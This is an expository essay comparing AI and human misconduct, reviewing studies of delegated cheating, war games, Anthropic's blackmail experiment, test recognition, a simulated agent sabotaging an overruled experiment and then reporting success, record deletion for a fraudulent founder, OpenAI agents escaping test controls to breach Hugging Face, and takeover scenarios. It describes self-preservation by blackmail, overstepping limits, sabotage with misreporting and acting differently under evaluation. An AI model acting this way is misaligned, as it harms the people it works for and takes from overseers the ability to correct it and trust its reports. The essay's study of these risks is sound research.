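The best evidence about honesty comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), in which people reported ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each spot they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Other participants had a simple computer program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

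- **Rules.** They told the program which number to report for each possible roll. About 75% were honest.
- **Examples.** They chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, one that cheated sometimes, or one that always reported a six. About 50% were honest.
- **A goal.** They set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

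Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. People can turn a dial towards profit and avoid thinking about the false reports the machine then makes, whereas writing the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" is plainly lying.

The 15% figure probably overstates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead, but that doesn't rule out some confusion about what the dial did. The 95% figure may also be too high, because the die appeared on a screen, and people cheat more when they roll a die in private.

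In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for a human or an AI agent, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. People asked humans and machines to cheat about equally often, so they don't seem much more tempted to cheat through a machine that takes written instructions than through a human assistant. But about half of the human agents told to cheat as much as possible reported the rolls honestly instead, although they could earn a bonus by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed such instructions 98% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

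The researchers then repeated the experiment with taxes. People earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The models cheated less often when the money went to a charity, but they still usually cheated. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, and the models carried out roughly 60–95%.

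An obedient agent can therefore make human conduct worse even if nobody becomes less honest. Suppose 100 managers each tell an assistant to backdate a contract. If the assistants behaved like the agents in these experiments, 25 to 40 would comply if they were human and 60 to 95 if they were AI. Much of the honesty in an office comes from people who refuse dishonest instructions, and replacing them with obedient machines removes that honesty. AI agents also make delegation easier, so people will delegate more often.

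Warnings helped, but not reliably. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases, but the other three models mostly continued. Only an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked on all four models, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

Companies have since replaced all four models, and they could train new ones to refuse such requests. The stakes were also only a few cents, and a person who refuses to lie for that amount might still lie to keep a job. Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss.

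### War games

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a war game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon against a crowd of Chinese militia boats. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the teams had to choose a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately.

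GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This makes GPT-3.5 look the most human, but it was also the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels. Counting matches gives opening fire the same weight as increasing weapons production. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they weren't more aggressive in every way, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets.

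The researchers had told each model to simulate a team of human players, so the results partly measure how well it could imitate experts. The models weren't very good at this. The simulated players agreed with one another far too easily, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change their choices.

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers against each other. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered.

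That result is alarming, but comparing the models with people would require human experts to play Payne's game under the same rules. The real-world record is a poor baseline. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but players in war games sometimes use them because nobody dies if they make a mistake. Lamparth and colleagues cite older evidence that points the same way as Payne's result. When the US military tried replacing human players with computer models decades ago, play became more "rational" and involved more use of nuclear weapons.

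### Good answers and good conduct

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the ethical competence of language models, and concluded that most check whether a model agrees with people about carefully chosen cases. Agreement is a poor way to find out whether AI is *better* than people, because a model that disagreed with us for good reasons would score lower. Asking people which answer they prefer avoids that problem but rewards good writing, so they might well choose a chatbot's polished advice over a doctor's better but blunter advice.

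A model may also have seen the test in training. Studies based on advice columns can avoid this problem by using new dilemmas, as Meincke and colleagues did. It is much harder to avoid with the prisoner's dilemma, which thousands of textbooks explain. Affonso labelled the choices "Option J" and "Option F" instead of "cooperate" and "defect", but used the standard payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 5. A model may therefore give the textbook answer in the test but act differently when it has to divide real work with a colleague.

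Most importantly, a model can give good moral answers and still act wrongly. GPT-4, whose answers seemed more virtuous than the best students' in Aharoni and colleagues' test, is also one of the models that followed 98% of the instructions to lie about a die roll. GPT-4o gave advice that raters found more moral than a professional ethicist's, and it followed the instructions to lie just as often. Many people who condemn lying would also pad an expense claim, but half the human agents refused to lie even when lying would have earned them money.

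## AI agents compared with employees under pressure

The models in the die-roll experiments lied because somebody told them to. Employees also do wrong without being told to, to keep a job, hit a target or please a client. Researchers have put AI agents under similar pressure in simulated workplaces, and in the best-known experiment most of the models blackmailed an executive at least some of the time.

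### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models, including its own and models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played Alex, an agent that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned from the company's emails that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and install a system with a more global outlook. The emails also showed that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair.

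Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried it in 96 of 100 runs. In one message, Claude threatened to send evidence of the affair to Kyle's wife and the board unless he cancelled the wipe. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, but several other models had much lower rates.

Anthropic also ran a version in which Alex had no assigned goal, and in which the emails said that the new system had the same priorities and simply worked better. This separates the threat to Alex from the threat to its mission:

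| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail with the threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 seems to have blackmailed Kyle only to pursue the goal in its instructions. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him almost as often without a goal to protect as with one. When Anthropic removed both the goal and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

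In another version, the company promised not to replace Alex, but a rival that shared Alex's goal asked for secret defence blueprints. All 16 models leaked them in at least some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. In the most extreme version, which Anthropic itself called extremely contrived, Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and Alex could cancel the emergency call. Nine of the ten models in that test let him die in at least some runs.

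The models often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. An article in Lawfare points out that a court would treat the same reasoning from a human extortionist as proof of intent. Explicit rules reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs when Anthropic told it not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage.

### Whether people would do the same

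Critics objected that Anthropic had built the scenario to make blackmail attractive, and that many sane people in Alex's position would do the same. The first part is true, since Anthropic's researchers kept rewriting the emails to make two of their own models misbehave more often. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also acknowledged that mentioning the affair so close to the threat may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use it.

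*contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* replies that such tests are meant to show whether a model can behave this way, and under what framing, not how it usually behaves. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also means that the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often agents would blackmail people in real offices.

The second part of the objection is a guess, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts people in the same scenario. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI scheming more generally for lacking proper control conditions, and compares it with early claims that apes had learned language. Anthropic's experiment included a control in which the models faced no threat and no conflict of goals, but it had no human group.

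A human version of the blackmail experiment would be hard to run. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers convince participants that they were about to lose their jobs and then let them find a boss's secrets. Volunteers who knew the company was fictional might blackmail the boss for fun.

Alex's situation may also match more than one human situation. If wiping Alex is like killing a person, blackmail looks like self-defence and most people would forgive it. If wiping Alex is like dismissing an employee, blackmail is a crime that dismissed employees rarely seem to commit. The version without a goal is closer to a dismissal, since the company only wanted a better system and was entitled to one. Some defenders of the experiment add that self-preservation, though a good excuse for a person, is a frightening motive in an AI system.

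Without a human baseline, we can't tell from the blackmail rates whether AI behaves better or worse than people. Claude Opus 4's rate of 96% would be almost ten times the human rate if 10% of office workers would blackmail Kyle, but slightly below it if 97% would. Neither side can use the figure to settle the status quo argument. Researchers can still use the rates to compare models or to see whether a threat changes a model's conduct. And no company would want an email assistant that blackmails its managers when threatened, even if most people would do the same.

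The closest human comparison for this kind of misconduct is workplace fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners estimates that organisations lose about 5% of their revenue to fraud, but this is its members' judgement, and it doesn't measure how many employees are dishonest. A rough rate of dishonesty comes from the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff facing severe sales targets opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. By 2016 the bank had fired about 5,300 people over five years. Its chief executive put this at about 1% of the retail bank's staff each year, a figure that excludes anyone the bank didn't catch.

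Even a perfect count of fraud would be a poor match for Anthropic's experiment, because it would show how many employees commit misconduct out of the whole workforce, while Anthropic measured how often AI models did so when tempted. Suppose that in one year, five of a company's 10,000 employees learn that they will lose their jobs and also find proof of their boss's affair. If one of the five uses the proof for blackmail, the rate is 0.01% among all employees but 20% among those who were tempted, which is the rate comparable to Anthropic's.

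Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s did measure how often people misbehave when tempted. In the best-known version, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks each time he answered a question wrong. The shocks were fake. Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. Ordinary people can clearly do terrible things in a contrived situation. But Milgram's participants had no job to lose, and they did wrong by obeying the person in charge, as the models did when people told them to lie about a die roll, whereas Alex turned against its employer.

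Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed Milgram's records in 2019 and found that participants who believed the other man was in pain were more likely to stop.

### Newer models and the recognition of tests

Claude Opus 4, by contrast, resorted to blackmail more often when it judged the situation to be real. Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario another 500 times with an added instruction to work out first whether it was a test. Claude blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs it judged real, which were 21% of the total, and in 6.5% of those it judged a test, which were 65%.

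This suggests that tests may understate how badly a model would behave in a real job. But Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways. For example, Claude may have been more likely to write that the danger was real in runs where it was already inclined to act against Kyle.

The notice, a short paragraph about tests, seems to have reduced blackmail about as much as the explicit ban did. Even if Claude blackmailed Kyle in every run where it reached no verdict, the overall rate with the notice would be about 30%, compared with 86% or 96% without it.

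By 2026, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI almost never blackmailed Kyle. Independent researchers repeated the experiment that year with 22 models from nine developers, and also tested some of them in the espionage and server-room scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 0–1% of runs in every condition, even when their instructions said that no human would review their actions. The older GPT-4.1 still blackmailed Kyle in 91% of runs.

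Other developers had not caught up. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed Kyle in 94% of runs, leaked the documents in 98% and let him die in all 100 runs. Safety instructions reduced its blackmail rate only to 73%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed him in 95% of runs. A model that avoided one crime could still commit another. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed Kyle but leaked documents in 49% of runs.

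The low rates could mean that developers trained the newer models to behave better, or that these models recognised the test. Both are probably true to some extent. Anthropic has reported substantial progress from training aimed at this kind of behaviour. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test and described how it was designed to manipulate the model. The scenario has been public since June 2025, so newer models may have read about it in training. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. peralice also found that a line saying that a test measured its behaviour made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less.

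Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) looked for new kinds of misconduct in newer models. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would appear to run but change nothing. It then reported success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions.

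Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, more often than any other model. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so it didn't sabotage less often when it suspected a test. Of the other 11 models, only one acted secretly, in a single run. Many of them stopped or changed the experiment without permission, but they told the team. An employer might dismiss a person for doing that, but could find out what had happened and undo it.

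Lynch and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 assist Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the agent sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left the payment out of a reply to a worried investor, and deleted the record of it at Marcus's request. It refused only when he wanted to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it secretly warned the investors after Marcus had told it to stop taking action. Human assistants might also differ in whether they would cover up a fraud or expose it, but an employer can usually get to know which kind of person it has hired, whereas here the same model did both.

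Lynch and colleagues found these cases by deliberately looking for misconduct, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. Real incidents are better evidence, but there are few. Anthropic knew of no real case of this kind of misconduct in 2025. Lynch and colleagues describe one that has happened since. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

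### Targets, bosses and clients

Most pressure at work is milder than a threat of destruction, and the evidence on milder pressure is more favorable to AI. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine current models on a task that researchers have also studied in human auditors. Each model helped a fictional auditor estimate how much a manufacturer should set aside for costs such as unpaid bills or warranty repairs. The company's own figure was $1.1 million lower than the auditors expected. Its managers gave two reasons, each explaining $550,000 of the difference, but had documents for only one, so the right answer was halfway between the two figures.

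Somebody then disputed the model's estimate without offering new evidence. When the client's finance chief asked for a lower figure, which would have made the company look more profitable, the models lowered their estimates in 2 of 371 trials. The six OpenAI and Anthropic models did so in only 10 of 538 trials when a senior partner or a colleague at Jordan's firm asked. Two smaller models that anyone can download complied much more often. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate every time the partner asked, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48 trials.

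Next, the finance chief hinted that Jordan might get a job with the client if the audit went well. The models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the finance chief mentioned an office move instead. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models referred it to someone more senior in 72% of trials, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

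Wang cites studies in which human auditors gave way to instructions from superiors and pressure from clients, and in which career and financial incentives mostly moved them towards the client's position. The leading models look better than people on this task. Wang calls the comparison indirect, because the requests were milder than those in the classic human experiments and the case file laid out the evidence item by item. The hint of a job was also aimed at Jordan rather than the model, and an agent with no career can easily turn down a job meant for someone else. Real AI auditors would share that advantage.

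AI agents seem more likely to misbehave when given targets than when given hints. In a simulation from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents had to meet a labour cost target that became harder over time. The final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid the illegal wage. None did in a matching simulation where the target stayed the same. *CoffeeBench* (2026) also observed no misconduct when agents running competing coffee businesses simply tried to earn as much as they could.

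Employees at Wells Fargo also broke rules under unrealistic targets. Five models out of eight is a far higher proportion than 1% of staff a year, but a share of models isn't directly comparable to an annual share of staff. Every agent in the simulation also had a target it could not meet legally, while some bank employees could presumably meet theirs or quit.

Ignorance of the rules doesn't fully explain this behavior either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models in 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that they could reach by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. When the researchers later asked models to judge what they had done, the models often called it unethical.

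### Teams that leave safety to somebody else

Companies increasingly give large jobs to teams of AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams could get more done but behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

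In one task, agents wrote a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. Even if it never treated anyone by mistake, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. To stay within the budget, it could treat at most 14 patients, which meant missing at least half of the sepsis cases.

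A single agent did the whole job in some runs. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

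Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, teams did all three less often. Averaged over the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points.

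That is good evidence for their explanation, but the reader model had information about how each run ended, which may have influenced its judgements. In the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

The idea comes from research on people. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help in time, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

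A person in trouble needs only one helper, however. If five bystanders each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69<sup>5</sup>, or 84%, almost exactly the same as the chance that a lone bystander helps. This is only a rough estimate because real bystanders influence one another, but it is consistent with a study by Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) of public conflicts filmed by security cameras in three countries. Somebody stepped in about nine times out of ten, and was more likely to do so when more people were present.

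The AI teams did worse than this. They noticed fewer problems than a single agent did, even though Srinivasan and colleagues counted a problem as noticed if *any* of the nine agents noticed it. One likely reason is that the agents were copies. Nine people differ in how nosy, stubborn or conscientious they are, but if one copy of a model treats a problem as outside its assignment, the others probably will too. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a cause. The programmer agents also had narrow assignments and could not message each other, which would have made people less watchful too. No human team did the same tasks, so we don't know how much less watchful people would have been.

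*EAIR* (2026) found a simpler version of the problem among customer-service agents. Together, the agents were allowed to pay out at most $40 in compensation per quarter, and each could approve payments of up to $20 on its own. They exceeded the $40 limit in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents had each made payments that were individually permitted. The average total was already over the limit under mild pressure to meet performance targets, at $63, and stronger pressure raised it to $72.

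Making one individual responsible helps people act in an emergency, and it helped the AI teams too. First-aid instructors teach students to point at one person in a crowd and tell that person to call an ambulance. Srinivasan and colleagues got the most reliable improvement by naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program. Having the agents review each other's work or giving them a group chat did not reliably close the gap.

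### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face involved far more agents than any of these teams. OpenAI dates it to July 2026, and Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) reports that the company disclosed its role on 21 July. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

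*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who says that the agent had not rebelled and that its way out "was to cheat, basically." He may be right about the motive, but that would do little to reassure Hugging Face.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents correctly recognised during the incident that they were taking a well-known public test, but this did not protect the real company they broke into. The paper also reproduced similar behaviour in simulations.

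*The Hugging Face Incident*, an online account that draws on an analysis by METR, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in these events, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. At least 20 asked themselves whether they should join in, and three considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

If 700 employees took part in a burglary, at least one would probably tell a manager, the police or a newspaper. In the Army survey that Arkin used, about half the soldiers said they would report a comrade who had harmed an innocent civilian. Even if only one employee in a hundred were willing to report the burglary, about seven of the 700 would speak up. But OpenAI names only two models behind the intrusion. If copies of a model tend to make the same choice, 700 agents give far fewer than 700 independent chances for one to object.

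## Average conduct and the risk of catastrophe

Two AI systems with the same average conduct can fail in very different ways. One may fail a little all the time, while the other works perfectly for years and then fails everywhere at once. The status quo argument doesn't account for this difference. According to that argument, AI systems would need no special concern if they behaved better than people on average, in offices as well as on the roads.

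### A million officials or a million copies

If a country employs a million officials to pay pensions, and each has a 1% chance per year of going badly wrong, perhaps by stealing the money, an average of 10,000 will fail each year. If their failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the total will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300 and will effectively never reach a million. Colleagues can cover for the officials who fail.

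Now the country replaces them with a million copies of one AI model. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that a fault in the model makes every copy fail, leaving nobody in the country with a pension. Otherwise they all work perfectly. The expected number of failures is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year, a tenth of what it was before. But if the country can cope with 10,000 failures and not a million, the AI system is more dangerous despite its better average. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one total failure is 1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or about 5%.

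The copies would have a clean record until the year they failed. Because they share the fault, a year of work by a million of them counts as only one trial. By the 3/*n* rule, the country would need about 3,000 years without a failure to be confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

So AI that behaves no worse than humans on average may still warrant special concern. But these numbers are made up, and a shared fault doesn't always cause failures everywhere at once. Waymo's school bus fault was in every car, but it mattered only when a car met a bus. For all the copies to fail together, something must trigger the fault in all of them at the same time, such as a bad update or a false news story that they all read.

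### People fail together too

The example also makes people look safer than they are, because officials obey the same leaders and believe the same rumours, so their failures are correlated. Correlation is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. A correlation of just 0.01 between any two officials' failures would raise the standard deviation from about 100 to about 10,000, and a year with 30,000 failures would no longer be very surprising.

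History has much worse cases, including wars and financial panics. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials across the country reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. So many officials inflated their reports because they feared or believed in the same leader. A defender of AI can fairly object to any comparison that treats their decisions as independent.

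Even then, some village officials hid grain from the state so that people could eat. Copies of one model do not differ in character the way officials do, and a leader who controlled a million obedient copies would not need to frighten any of them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is one of the few studies that directly compare how often people and models err together. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and the majority's answer counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

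The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine models with this correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Across three sets of questions, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, while groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

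People's errors are therefore correlated too, but apparently only about half as much. The human figure is rough because Kohli drew answers at random from the pool for each question instead of following individual people. Using the human majority's answer as the correct one may also have made people look better than they are.

### Models from different developers

A country can use models from several developers. If they fail independently, a fault in one leaves the others working. Suppose two developers' models each run half of the pension offices, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a fault that makes all its copies fail. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing every office in a given year is 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 1,000 if one model ran them all.

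That is a big improvement, but it depends on the independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models make the same error. When both have the same error rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, it becomes:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

They measured the correlation in 15 publicly downloadable models by having them judge whether factual claims were true. The average correlation, based on a readout of the models' internal activity, was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. The models' written answers gave a similar overall figure of 0.25. With a correlation of 0.26, the chance of losing every pension office is 0.000001 + 0.26 × 0.000999, or about 1 in 3,800. The second developer therefore makes total failure about four times less likely, rather than the thousand times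 less likely it would be if the failures were independent.

The second developer also makes a partial failure more likely. The chance that at least one of the two models fails, and with it at least half the offices, is about 1 in 575. If the country can't absorb half a million failures either, it is worse off with two developers than with one. A hundred developers running 10,000 offices each would be much safer, but only a few companies make the leading models.

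Better models may also be more alike in their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists likely causes, including shared training data and similar training pressures. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this can pass on hidden weaknesses.

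We can't work out how often all the models fail together from the correlations between pairs, even if those are accurate. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently, so the correlation between every pair is zero. If the third fails only when exactly one of the other two does, all three never fail together, but if it fails only when the other two both fail or both succeed, all three fail together a quarter of the time.

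*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes this point and tests it on 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, about twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Even so, a risk estimate based on pairs could be too low.

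These are mistakes about facts, language and mathematics, not misconduct. Nobody knows whether rare faults in conduct are correlated at anywhere near 0.26, and the correlation could well be lower. Blackmail rates differed enormously between developers, so conduct evidently depends a lot on each company's training choices.

The closest evidence about how models act comes from simulated trading. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The rest of the trading was more strongly correlated among more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance in that remainder.

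In a simulated market, agreement among AI traders helped when their information was right and did harm when it was wrong. At first, the AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. Ross and colleagues then showed every AI trader the same commentary, which wrongly said that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. This result partly reflects obedience, because the commentary also told the traders to use the lower figure.

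### Correcting every copy at once

One advantage of a shared fault is that a single fix can correct it everywhere. Waymo could send corrected software to its whole fleet, whereas a government would need years of training and discipline to change the habits of a million officials.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a related point about hiring. Critics worry that if every firm screens applicants with the same algorithm, the people it rejects will never find work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs stays the same, so the same number of people go without one. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm produces the results than when many different ones do.

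This is a good answer for faults that cause many small, visible harms. It does not apply well to catastrophe, because the number of jobs limits how many people a bad hiring algorithm can exclude, but no similar limit applies to how many pension offices can fail. Correction also works only if somebody notices the fault in time and can still reach the copies. Some developers let anyone download their models and can't recall those copies.

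An update system that can correct every copy of an AI can also spread a fault to every copy. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but the crashed computers couldn't simply download the repair, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. Releasing updates to a few copies first would reduce this danger, but it would also leave known faults in the other copies for longer.

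### Faster and more capable wrongdoers

The same rate of misconduct can also do more harm when each wrongdoer works faster or reaches more people. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes future AI systems that are very numerous and "think very quickly". He also expects AI to take over part of the work of deploying these systems, work that people now have to understand.

Suppose a pharmacist misreads a dosage rule and fills ten prescriptions incorrectly before a colleague notices the next day. If a model that makes the same error serves 10,000 pharmacies, it fills 100,000 prescriptions incorrectly in that time. With so many mistakes, somebody would probably notice sooner, but the warning would still have to reach someone who can stop the system. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

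Capability also affects how easily wrongdoers can be stopped. Yampolskiy points out that the resources people have are often enough to stop human wrongdoers but may not be enough against a more capable AI. A burglar faces police who are roughly as clever as he is and far more numerous. The human record therefore shows how much harm people do when those trying to stop them are at least as capable. Suppose people and AI systems each attempt 100 frauds, and investigators stop 90 of the human frauds but only 50 of the AI ones. The AI systems then commit five times as many successful frauds, although they were no more dishonest.

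Grace doubts that intelligence is such a decisive advantage. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. But these examples compare individuals, and the total amount of AI matters too. Grace accepts this, writing that AI systems with a combined capability only slightly above that of the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could.

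Defenders can also use AI. Banks could use one model to look for fraud by another, and the first would work just as fast as the second. That could keep fraudsters from gaining an advantage, provided the two models don't share blind spots. If both accept the same false claim, as the models in Gorbett and colleagues' tests sometimes did, the check won't detect it.

### When the harm can't be undone

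A country can average its losses over many years only if it survives the worst loss. After an ordinary fraud, a court can jail the culprit and the bank can repay its customers. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts and banks themselves, the good years needed to offset the loss might never come.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how a society could become unable to recover from a correlated failure of its automated systems. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few systems into conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail. Their failures make conditions less familiar for other systems, which then fail too, and frightened people make things worse. By then, people may depend on these systems too much to manage without them.

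Christiano also argued that good conduct before that point might not continue. If training produces AI systems that seek influence, they benefit from looking harmless only while people can still correct or replace them, so years of excellent average conduct would be poor evidence of how they would behave later. He thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems but said he didn't know how often. He also warned that if people deal promptly with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger.

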